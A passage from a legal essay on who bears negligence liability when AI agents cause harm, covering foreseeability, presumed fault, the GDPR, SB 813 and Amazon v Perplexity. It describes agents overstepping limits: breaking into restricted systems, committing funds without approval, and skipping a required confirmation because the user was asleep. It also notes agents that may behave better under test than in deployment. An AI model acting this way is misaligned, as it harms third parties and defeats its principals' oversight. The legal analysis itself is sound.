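A careful operator's most natural defence is that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. The strength of that defence depends on what the operator had to foresee. IMDA's group distinguished between foreseeing that the agent might cause some harm, that it might cause the type of harm that occurred, and that it might cause harm in the way it did.

Courts generally do not require the operator to foresee how the harm happens. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody would have expected an explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and that was enough for liability. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals money from other people's accounts. Its operator may not have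 foreseen theft but should have foreseen financial loss, if only from bad trades.

This approach would cover many surprising acts, but the result depends on how a court describes the harm. If the type of harm in the wholesaler's case is "financial loss to a supplier", any firm that automates its orders could foresee it. If it is "damage from breaking into a computer system", the wholesaler has a better defence. The group acknowledged that type and manner can be hard to tell apart. It also thought Alice could argue that hacking a cloud provider was an abnormal escalation from booking a class.

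Some members of the group gave a more demanding answer, much like the argument that public reports put every operator on notice. They thought operators should foresee that agents will exceed their instructions, and could be accepting that risk by giving an agent a web browser. But the group recognised that a court would still need to identify a defined type of harm.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, proposes a compromise for American cases in which an agent injures someone. When deciding whether a developer owed a duty at all, courts would treat it as foreseeable in general that agents may hurt people by malfunctioning, pursuing the wrong goal or falling into the wrong hands. They would examine foreseeability in detail only later, when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote. Abungu argues that developers often choose performance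 over predictability and should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability.

The supplier's loss is financial, so it falls outside this proposal. The wholesaler did not design the model, but it chose what its agent could access, and a sensible test would start from that choice. A firm that lets an agent log in to suppliers' sites should foresee that the agent may log in where it should not. The firm has much less reason to foresee that the agent will mine cryptocurrency on a supplier's servers. On this test the wholesaler would probably lose on foreseeability, but it could still win the case by showing that it took reasonable precautions against unauthorised logins.

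Singapore's courts require "proximity", a sufficiently close relationship between the parties, as well as foreseeable harm before they find a duty. Otherwise a firm could owe a duty to an unlimited number of people. The supplier deals directly with the wholesaler, so it should find proximity easy to show. A stranger whose data leaked from the supplier's system would find it harder.

### Judging the agent's design

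Negligence usually concerns what people did. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that also examines how the agent was built. In one of the incidents behind it, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would ask whether the system should have let the agent make such a commitment without checking with him.

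Despite its name, the standard does not ask whether the agent behaved like a reasonable person. It requires four design features:

- a confirmation step before high-risk acts, such as those that are irreversible or affect outsiders
- a display of sources and uncertainty when people may rely on the agent's advice
- regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal
- tamper-evident logs of instructions, actions and approvals

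A court could look for these in the agent's code, interface and logs without deciding whether a particular output was reasonable. In a related proposal, *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) treats an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of the care that the people behind it took.

Yao presents the standard mainly as a duty on developers, but operators also affect whether an agent meets it. If the wholesaler knowingly turned off a confirmation step, it could bear more of the blame. If the agent never had such a step, Yao would look first to whoever gave it such wide powers, which might be the developer or the firm that deployed it.

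Yao compares an agent that chooses how to reach an assigned goal to an independent contractor, while Weil and colleagues compare it to an employee. Yao's comparison would help the wholesaler avoid liability. The employee comparison seems closer here, because the wholesaler has more control over the agent than most clients have over a contractor. It writes the agent's instructions, sets its permissions and can cut off its access halfway through a task.

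Yao's proposal combines a duty of effort with strict liability for defective design, which the developer would bear if an agent abandoned its assigned goal altogether. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions and that people may get used to clicking through confirmation requests. An agent could have all four features and still ask for approval so often that nobody reads the requests.

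### Whether "reasonable" is too vague to enforce

Critics of a duty of effort can object that nobody knows what "reasonable" requires until a judge decides. They can cite *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), in which the Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce an order requiring a reasonable security programme.

LabMD was a medical laboratory in Georgia. Somebody had installed a file-sharing program on a billing department computer, which exposed a file containing personal information on about 9,300 patients. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found the company's data security inadequate and ordered it to set up a comprehensive programme "reasonably designed" to protect the information. A court threw out the order because it did not tell LabMD to do, or stop doing, anything specific.

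Judge Tjoflat explained the problem by imagining a contempt hearing. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme would include a certain safeguard, and LabMD's expert disagrees. The order does not mention the safeguard, so the judge cannot find clear and convincing evidence that LabMD violated the order. If the judge adds the safeguard, the FTC can come back and ask for another, and eventually the court is in effect running the company's security.

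The ruling is less damaging to the negligence standard than it first appears. The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's careless security was an unfair practice under the statute the FTC enforces. It objected to an order that exposed the company to contempt without telling it what to do. A judge in a damages case has the easier task of deciding whether the defendant in one past accident should have taken a particular precaution. Courts have long made such decisions, in cases about tugs and barges as well as computers.

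The FTC responded by writing more detailed orders. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, described changes it had made partly because of *LabMD*. The new orders still required a comprehensive security programme, but they added specific safeguards aimed at the failures in each case, such as staff training, access controls, encryption and monitoring for security incidents. They also required more evidence from the outside assessors who checked compliance, and required senior officers to certify the company's compliance every year.

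A court dealing with an agent could likewise order the wholesaler to remove the agent's access to the supplier's site by Friday and have a qualified person confirm the removal in writing. That would avoid the problem with an order to "use the purchasing agent with reasonable care", which would probably be unenforceable in the Eleventh Circuit. But such an order helps only the firm that receives it, and usually arrives after something has gone wrong. Before then, the wholesaler has to judge for itself which precautions are reasonable. After an accident, the supplier has to prove that the wholesaler judged badly, using records that the wholesaler holds.

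## The case for making the operator prove its diligence

Presumed fault would reverse that burden, so the wholesaler would have to pay for the break-in unless it proved it had been careful. It might pay nothing if it had removed unnecessary passwords, tested its agent and kept evidence of both.

### Why the burden would fall on the operator

The main argument is that the wholesaler has better access to the evidence, since it holds the agent's logs and settings. IMDA's working group discussed evidential presumptions as an alternative to strict liability. Some members thought fault was uniquely hard to prove with AI, but others thought courts could handle it as they handle other complicated evidence.

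TechEquity, an American advocacy group whose principles appear in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would go further and make developers, vendors and deployers prove "that their tools do not create harm". Read literally, that is closer to a duty of result, because an operator whose agent had caused harm could never prove that it had not.

Even if a court orders the wholesaler to hand over its logs and settings, the supplier would still need an expert to interpret them, and it cannot demand records that the wholesaler never made. Reversing the burden of proof would matter most when records are sparse, when the claim is too small to justify an expert, or in the many European countries where parties have narrower rights to each other's documents than in America.

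Courts reason similarly in contempt cases. A party that claims it cannot comply with a court order must produce evidence of that inability, although producing evidence is a lighter burden than proving a case.

The argument from expertise is weaker. A large bank may understand its agents far better than the people they harm do, but a small wholesaler may know less about software than the supplier does. The wholesaler could not explain why the model broke in, and perhaps nobody could. Presumed fault is fairest if the wholesaler has to prove only what it did to prevent a break-in, since it is well placed to know that.

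### Canada's due diligence defence

In 1970 the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired a company called Cherokee to dispose of its rubbish. Cherokee buried springs on a site beside a creek and piled rubbish on top until the mound sloped down to within twenty feet of the water. The creek became polluted, and a court convicted Cherokee. Prosecutors also charged the city, but the judge at its first trial found that the city had nothing to do with the actual disposal.

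In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), Justice Dickson, writing for the Supreme Court of Canada, recognised a category of offence between full crimes and offences that allow no excuse. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused committed the forbidden act. The accused can then avoid conviction by proving that, more likely than not, it took all reasonable care. Canadian lawyers call this "strict liability" and use "absolute liability" for offences with no such defence.

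Dickson placed the burden on the accused because it is usually the only party with the means of proof, particularly when it is a large and complex corporation. He also knew of no evidence that absolute liability produced greater care, and asked whether someone already taking every reasonable precaution would take any more. This is a good reply to the claim that strict liability makes operators more careful, but it does not answer Weil's point that strict liability can also make a firm consider whether to engage in the activity at all.

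To prove diligence, an employer must show that it set up "a proper system" to prevent the offence and took reasonable steps to keep that system working. The wholesaler's instruction to stay out of restricted systems would be, at best, a small part of such a system. Withholding the relevant passwords would contribute more. The wholesaler would also need to show that somebody periodically checked that the agent had not acquired new passwords.

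Only the firm's own diligence counts, meaning the diligence of the people who direct it. An employee's lapse does not automatically defeat the defence, unlike in the case of the English concrete company, which was held in contempt because of its local managers. By analogy, the agent's disobedience would not settle the case against the wholesaler.

Dickson also made responsibility depend on whether the accused could and should have controlled the activity where the pollution occurred. A contract with somebody else does not settle that. A householder who pays for rubbish collection is probably not responsible if the collector tips the rubbish into a river, but a large corporation that hires a small, inexperienced contractor to dispose of industrial pollutants is in a very different position. An operator that bought a finished agent from a vendor could face the same question about any settings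 it was able to change.

The court never decided whether the city had been diligent. Nobody had presented evidence directed to that defence, so it ordered a new trial.

Dickson thought the reversed burden was fair because the alternative was a conviction with no defence. An operator facing a civil claim has a more favourable alternative, ordinary negligence, so his reasoning about who holds the evidence applies to operators better than his reasoning about fairness does. But an operator that fails to prove its care in a civil case has to pay compensation and is not convicted, so a mistake is less serious.

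### Britain's offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud

British law uses a similar structure for companies whose people commit certain crimes on their behalf. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if somebody who performs services for it pays a bribe to win it business. The company has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created a similar offence for fraud. That offence came into force on September 1, 2025 and applies only to large organisations. A company has a defence if it proves that its procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances, or that it was reasonable to have none.

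By the time anybody asks whether the procedures were "adequate", a bribe has already been paid, so the defence would never work if the word meant "successful". A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Bribery Act in 2019 concluded that "adequate" should mean no more than "reasonable in all the circumstances".

Under government guidance for both offences, companies should assess their risks, adopt procedures in proportion to them, and investigate the people who act on their behalf. They should also have commitment from senior managers, provide training, and regularly monitor and review their procedures. A company therefore has to show that its procedures fit its own risks. For an agent operator, the equivalent would be a record of what its agent could reach, what damage the agent could do there, and what limits the operator chose as a result.

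Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 employees, tried the bribery defence before a London jury in 2018. It argued that a firm of its size, with most staff in one office, did not need elaborate controls, and it pointed to its general policies on honesty and its system for approving payments. It had also reported the bribes to the authorities itself. The jury still convicted it. The company was dormant by then, and the judge imposed no penalty. Juries do not give reasons, so it is unclear which missing procedure would have changed the verdict, but the case suggests that a small operator should not expect its size and a general policy to be enough.

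Neither offence covers what an AI agent does by itself, since both require a person to have committed the underlying crime. They are still useful models because Parliament was dealing with companies that can benefit from misconduct that their senior managers forbade and that outsiders struggle to trace to those managers.

### The EU's data protection rule

The European model is already part of civil law, and it covers some harm that agents cause. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people claim compensation when unlawful use of their personal data causes them damage. They claim against the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data. Under Article 82(3), the controller escapes liability if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

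The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a data controller that blamed someone for ignoring its instructions in *GP v juris GmbH* (C-741/21, 2024). A German lawyer who was a customer of juris, a legal database company, objected in writing in November 2018 to its use of his data for any marketing except newsletters. In January 2019 he received two advertising leaflets addressed to him by name. He complained in April, received another leaflet in May, and then had a bailiff deliver his objection.

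The company replied that it had a system for handling objections. It said the delay happened either because an employee had not followed instructions or because acting on the objections would have been too burdensome.

The court held that Article 82 is based on fault but puts the burden of proof on the controller. A controller must ensure that its employees apply its instructions correctly, so it cannot escape liability merely by proving that it gave instructions and someone disobeyed them. It must prove that no breach of its own data protection duties caused the damage. The judges reasoned that a lighter test would undermine the right to compensation.

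The claimant must still prove that the company broke the GDPR, that he suffered damage and that the breach caused it. Briefly losing control of his data can count as damage, however slight, but the breach alone is not enough.

Suppose the wholesaler were in Germany and its agent emailed the supplier a list of the wholesaler's customers, despite an instruction never to share it. The wholesaler would be in much the same position as juris. The ruling concerned a human employee, but it would be odd if a firm could more easily excuse itself by blaming software it had chosen and configured. To escape liability, the wholesaler would probably need evidence about its access controls and supervision.

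Taylor Wessing's *data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024) suggests that a controller might avoid liability if the person at fault was acting outside their duties and on their own account, a possibility the court did not address. This exception resembles the "frolic" in employment law and fits AI agents just as badly, because an agent does not act on its own account in any ordinary legal sense.

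The GDPR's rule is harder on operators than Canada's in one respect. In Canadian law, the test is whether the accused took all reasonable care. To be exempt from liability under Article 82(3), a controller must also show that none of its own breaches caused the damage, and the court said this exemption must be strictly limited. If nobody can reconstruct why an agent sent the list, an operator that fell short on some precaution may be unable to prove that the lapse didn't cause the damage. The GDPR's underlying duties are more forgiving, though, since it requires "appropriate" security measures, taking account of their cost and the state of the art.

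### Safe harbours and California's SB 813

Under all these models, an operator finds out whether its precautions were good enough only after something has gone wrong. A safe harbour would let it rely on an approved standard or an outside audit. In the strongest version, a certificate defeats the claim. In a weaker version, the court presumes that the certified firm was careful unless the claimant shows otherwise. In the weakest, the audit is one piece of evidence. California's SB 813 went through all three versions before it became law.

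The original bill, from March 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured somebody or damaged property, its developers, operators and users would have had a complete defence against any claim except one of intentional misconduct. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

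The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis gives the example of a company that buys a certified driving system for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. Operators would also have had a reason not to investigate a certified system, since what they learned might later help prove intent. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards.

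The bill's author agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption of due care, which a claimant could overcome with contrary evidence. The presumption protected only developers, so it would not have helped an operator like the wholesaler.

The final version became law on September 9, 2026, and is weaker still. According to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that someone's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. Because the provision mentions use, an operator could offer such an audit as evidence. The audits are voluntary, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for approving auditors, so operators may not benefit for some time.

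The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, said courts could already do something close to this. They argued that a company could always cite compliance with a good standard as evidence of care, and that a bad standard should not deprive victims of a claim. SB 813 also does not change the burden of proof.

The weak version seems the most defensible for agents because operators can change them so easily. The wholesaler might pass an audit in March, then switch to a new model in April and give the agent access to another supplier's site. A certificate that defeated every claim would still protect the wholesaler, even though nobody had examined the changed system. But the weak version gives the wholesaler less certainty, which was the main reason for offering a safe harbour.

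### The White House Accord's audits

Audits are also central to the White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to the Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), the accord's four layers are controls on the most advanced models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

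Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

A voluntary accord cannot create a defence in court, and this one covers the companies' frontier models rather than how a wholesaler sets up its purchasing agent. If the developer of the wholesaler's model passed its audit, the wholesaler could cite that as a reason for choosing the model, but the audit would not help it explain why the agent could read a supplier's password. The control standards could still become influential evidence of what reasonable care requires, particularly if Congress later writes them into law.

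Auditors themselves have asked for tighter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting those who do the work properly. Both auditors have a commercial interest, since Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and strict rules could keep out cheaper competitors. Nevertheless, good evidence from another industry supports their concern.

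### Whether firms would buy paperwork instead of control

The most common objection to presumed fault, and especially to safe harbours, is that operators will collect documents that look good in court without controlling their agents any better. The California committee warned of a "check-the-box" approach to safety but offered no data. Researchers have studied the problem elsewhere.

McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) compared large American companies' ethics and compliance programmes with their violations of workplace safety law. They did not find that the programmes reduced violations, and suggested that some companies might be using them as window dressing. The study cannot rule out that companies adopted programmes because their safety records were poor, but it still gives courts a reason not to treat a code of conduct and a training schedule as proof of control.

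A field experiment in Gujarat, India, provides stronger evidence about audits. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

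SB 813 adopts only part of that remedy. The agency must consider whether an auditor is independent and manages conflicts of interest. The audited firm can still pay its auditor at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. But an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Random assignment and repeat checks would reduce that incentive more directly.

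The other remedy is to require evidence that the controls work. Canada's defence already requires something close to this, since an employer must take steps to keep its system effective as well as set one up. In the Grok case, the companies described their safeguards at length, but a single test by the other side cast doubt on them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a decision to stop an agent would rest. Evaluators with this access would depend less on the operator's own account.

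For the wholesaler, tested performance could mean building a dummy supplier site with a restricted area, leaving a working password where the agent can find it, and counting how often the agent enters that area. To be 95% confident that the agent breaks in on fewer than 1 in 1,000 orders, the wholesaler would need about 3,000 test orders in a row without a break-in. Software can run many of these automatically, but a small firm would probably have to pay someone else to run the test. It would be simpler to remove the password and test whether the agent could still get in.

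Firms can game performance tests too. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Even if nobody at the wholesaler intends it, an agent might also behave better in a test than at work because the dummy site looks artificial or the test orders are too easy. A court should therefore give more weight to tests that resemble the agent's real work, and to spot checks of what it did on real orders.

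## Whether the duty belongs to the operator, the developer or the user

So far the wholesaler has mostly been the defendant, because it chose the agent's tasks and permissions. But the developer shaped how the model behaves, and an employee typed the instructions for that order. The cause may have been a password the wholesaler left accessible to the agent, behavior the model learned in training, or the employee's instruction to "get this order through whatever it takes".

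People who agree on the standard can still disagree about who should meet it. Lior and Weil both support strict liability, but Lior would impose it on whoever controls the agent, and Weil mainly on the developer. Under negligence, a court can examine each party separately, but the supplier then has to work out which of them was careless. Presumed fault works best against a party that holds the records, which may not be the operator if the agent runs on somebody else's servers.

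### Alice's midnight booking

IMDA's working group examined this question through a fictional case in which Alice's agent hacks a cloud provider. Company Y sells a personal assistant that clicks and types on a screen much as a person would. Its terms of use allow everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings and forbid illegal ones. They also warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for whatever it does.

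Alice gives the agent a secure link to a document, hosted by cloud provider Z, containing her name, phone number and credit card details, with a payment limit. Whenever she sets a new task, she tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact action, such as making a purchase or opening private data she has not already authorised.

The break-in happens on the night booking opens for Alice's class, when Z's service is down for maintenance that its service agreement allows. Z's security meets industry standards, but the agent gets in and causes the losses to Z and its other customers described earlier. The agent's written reasoning shows that it classified the break-in as a high-impact action and would normally have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

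If that reasoning is accurate, it helps Alice on causation, because a stronger instruction would probably have failed too. But the group warned that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision.

To decide what care each party owed, the group began with what each could control. The table condenses its analysis.

| Party | What it controls | What it could reasonably have done |
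|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and built-in limits on unsafe output | Train the model to follow instructions; add safeguards against illegal or harmful acts; disclose remaining weaknesses, such as how often the model asks for confirmation |
| Tool provider | How the browser tool works and who may use it | Perhaps block sites known to be harmful; the tool itself worked correctly |
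| Company Y | The agent's design, tools, security and approval features | Test whether the agent obeys instructions and avoids illegal acts; fix poor results; let users oversee it; disclose remaining risks |
| Alice | The task, the instructions, monitoring and approvals | Tell the agent to ask first, as she did; watch it work, though perhaps not constantly |
| Cloud provider Z | Little over the agent | Perhaps take precautions aimed specifically at agents |
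| Z's other customers | Only where they keep their documents | Nothing obvious |

Members disagreed about how much to expect of the developer. Some would limit its duty to general risks, such as false output, data leaks and vulnerability to malicious prompts, because it cannot anticipate every use of its model. They thought the firm that applies the model to a particular job should deal with the risks of that job. Others thought the developer had the most control over the model and should build in strong safeguards for everyone.

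A party that could have prevented the harm might still owe the victims no duty of care. Company Y may have been best placed to restrain the agent, but its relationship with Z's customers may be too distant to create that duty. A possible counterargument is that firms like Y intend many people to use their products, and customers already expect these firms to fix security flaws.

The group concluded that the break-in might have happened even though every party took reasonable care. This is only a possibility, because the case includes no information about what tests the developer or Company Y ran. A court would probably want to know whether either had checked what the agent does when a website it needs is unavailable, which is a fairly ordinary event. If neither had, the break-in would look less like an unavoidable accident.

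Alice also performs part of the operator's role by deciding which data the agent may open, but the group treated her as a user. The EU AI Act similarly excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from its definition of a deployer, an exemption the wholesaler could not claim.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An American appeals court has decided which party acts when an agent visits a website, though only under anti-hacking laws. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. It alleged that the Assistant entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and that Perplexity had refused to stop.

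On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She thought Amazon was likely to win because the account holders had given the Assistant permission to enter but Amazon had not. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data they had obtained and certify that it had done so.

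The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect and reversed it on August 4. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the court reasoned that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Comet runs on the user's own computer, which contacts Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating it.

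The judges held that the user accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. They therefore also rejected the remaining possibility, that Perplexity had used the Assistant as its instrument for getting in. The Assistant could not itself gain access, because the CFAA applies to people and companies. The opinion calls the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Since the CFAA also creates crimes, the court read any ambiguity against liability, concerned that a ruling for Amazon might expose ordinary users to prosecution.

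Bristows' *Agentic AI* criticises the result on the ground that the Assistant could not have navigated Amazon without instructions from Perplexity's servers, so attributing its acts wholly to the user seems artificial. This is a good objection to using the ruling as a general account of who controls an agent, but it is weaker against the ruling itself, because the judges had to decide only who had entered a computer under a statute aimed at hackers.

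The holding is narrow because it concerns Amazon's likely success on an early record, and the court expressly did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. In a footnote, the court also preserved Amazon's right to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* says the answer could change for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose provider's servers contact the website directly. The court distinguished an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, partly because Power Ventures' servers had contacted Facebook directly.

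Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). The appeals court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges.

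Some of the legal pressure may now shift to users. In September Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that shoppers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent's access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* suggests that suing the people who deploy an agent may be the better legal remedy. But it cites *Ryanair v. Booking*, in which a court held that a company that directs, induces or controls someone else's unlawful access may itself be liable. A provider could therefore be liable even when the connection comes from someone else's computer.

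Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, if the purchasing agent worked through the wholesaler's own computers, the wholesaler, not the developer, probably "accessed" the supplier's restricted system. That may not help the supplier much, because the CFAA requires intentional access and the wholesaler had told the agent to stay out. The supplier would probably do better with a negligence claim, which the ruling does not affect.

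The ruling also complicates the argument for presumed fault. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit vacates Amazon injunction; AI agent logs emerge as eDiscovery issue* points out that the user may hold the prompts while the provider holds much of the record of what the agent did. The provider may delete that record on its own schedule, even after the user has begun preserving its own records for a possible lawsuit. Making the wholesaler prove its care with logs it never had would be harsh. It might be fairer to expect the wholesaler to secure a right to the logs when it signs the contract, if the provider will agree.

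### Looking to the programmer instead

In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, caused a trading firm's program to sell Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to reverse the trades and argued that the firm had known they were a mistake. The court held that the relevant knowledge was what the program's programmer knew when writing it. The programmer had not known of the mistake, so the trades stood. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the trades as an obvious error.

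Looking to the programmer's state of mind makes sense when a program follows fixed rules. IMDA doubted that this test would work for an agent, which may make choices that no programmer or user contemplated. This test could also let the firm in control avoid responsibility by saying that no one expected the agent's choice. *Quoine* is about contracts and the Perplexity ruling is about hacking, so neither decides who owes a duty of care, but they show how easily the answer can shift between developer and user.

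### How the EU divides responsibility

European Union law assigns different duties to the firms that make AI systems and the firms that use them. Under the new Product Liability Directive, producers are strictly liable for damage caused by defects in AI systems that reach the EU market or enter service after December 9, 2026. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. An agent that breaks into a server to book a class might well be defective, but an unexpected act is not automatically a defect.

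A firm that substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control can become liable as a manufacturer. The wholesaler would probably not become liable in this way by changing its agent's permissions, though it might if it retrained the model.

The directive would do little for the victims of either break-in. Only individuals can claim under it, so the supplier and cloud provider Z could not. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data that people do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the customers who lost money to identity thieves would probably need another basis for their claims.

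Deployers have separate duties under the AI Act. A firm that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep logs. An agent that orders stock is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act itself also gives an injured outsider no right to compensation from a deployer. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. A supplier suing a careless wholesaler in Europe would still depend mainly on national negligence law, or on the GDPR if personal data was involved.

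### Disclaimers that pass the risk down

Contracts can put the risk on a party that has little power to reduce it. Company Y's terms made Alice responsible for all the agent's acts, although Y had designed the agent and Alice could only give it instructions. IMDA's group was concerned that the user would bear the whole burden if every firm in the chain used such terms. Singapore and some other countries restrict unfair disclaimers, but the group thought the limits for AI agents needed more study.

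Perplexity's terms may be a real example. Amazon (2025) wrote in a cease-and-desist letter that the terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Amazon was preparing to sue, so this is a hostile reading. But Bristows similarly warns business customers that their contracts may give them very little recourse against an AI supplier if its agent "goes rogue".

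Some such terms are fair. The group imagined a company whose agent buys goods and whose staff review the purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week, which would give its reviewers time to catch mistakes. A seller that agreed to this could plan for the risk and adjust its price.

Warnings are harder to assess. If a developer disclosed that its model bypassed access controls in 2% of tests when it could not otherwise finish a task, the wholesaler could use that figure to decide which passwords to withhold. It would learn almost nothing from a statement that "agents may act unexpectedly". The group recognised that specific warnings are difficult to write for an agent that can do almost anything, but a developer with test results can at least share them. A court should probably give the developer more credit for doing so than for a general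 disclaimer.

A disclaimer between the developer and the wholesaler does not bind the supplier, but it can determine which of the two firms eventually bears the loss. IMDA's group also thought a disclaimer might affect whether a duty existed or how far it extended. That argument seems weak against an outsider who had no chance to read the terms.

### Three ways to assign the duty

One answer is that each party should be responsible for what it controls, since that is what it can improve. The wholesaler would be responsible for the agent's permissions, the developer for the model's tendencies, and the employee who requested the order for the wording of that request, although the wholesaler would normally have to pay for an employee's carelessness at work. A firm that builds a custom agent would be responsible for more than one that buys a finished product, because it controls more of the agent.

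But the break-in may have needed both a reachable password and a model that would use it, in which case control does not identify a single responsible party. A rule based on control can also reward firms for giving it up. After the Perplexity ruling, WSGR Data Advisor advised AI firms to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their tools visit. That may be sound legal advice, but it does not make the tools safer. A developer that serves its model online can halt an agent by cutting off a customer's access, while a developer that releases its model for download cannot. It would be strange if the second developer owed a lesser duty for that reason alone. Courts could avoid this by asking what a party could and should have controlled, as Justice Dickson did in the case about the polluted creek.

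Another approach, suggested by the group, is for one firm to pay first and recover from the others. If the wholesaler paid the supplier's $2 million and a court then found the developer 30% responsible, the wholesaler could seek $600,000 from the developer. But if their contract capped the developer's liability at a year's fees of, say, $6,000, the wholesaler could be left with $1,994,000 of the loss. Legislators who want this system to divide losses by responsibility would have to restrict such caps, because otherwise the firm with the stronger bargaining position could keep its share close to zero.

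Making the developer pay first would avoid that problem and would usually give the claimant a richer firm to recover from. However, the developer may know almost nothing about the wholesaler's passwords or monitoring. It would have to raise its prices to cover claims caused by careless operators, so careful operators would bear part of the cost. An operator with real control over its agent, as the wholesaler has, seems the better first payer. The supplier also already knows who the wholesaler is.

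The last option is for each party to owe its own standard of care. The developer would have to test for break-ins and disclose the results, the wholesaler would have to restrict and monitor its agent, and the employee would have to give sensible instructions and respond to approval requests. This option fits existing negligence law best and does not hold one party liable for another's lapse. But the supplier bears the whole loss if everyone met their standard, and if someone did not, the supplier may have to sue several firms to find out who.

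The supplier's own carelessness could reduce its award under any of these rules. Amazon's argument that website owners are best placed to guard against agents supports a right to keep agents out, but a defendant could also use it to argue that the supplier should have done more to protect its restricted area. The defendant's argument would be weak if the supplier had taken normal precautions, as Z had.

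These answers can be combined. A court or legislature could make the wholesaler pay first unless it proved its own diligence, and then divide the loss according to what each firm could and should have controlled. That would give the supplier an obvious defendant without making the wholesaler pay for a defect it could not have found. The supplier could still pursue the developer for such a defect, but it would face the same problems of proof. Alice should not have to pay first under this approach because, unlike Company Y, she could not test the agent or change most of its settings.

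## Limits, tests and supervision that an operator could be expected to use

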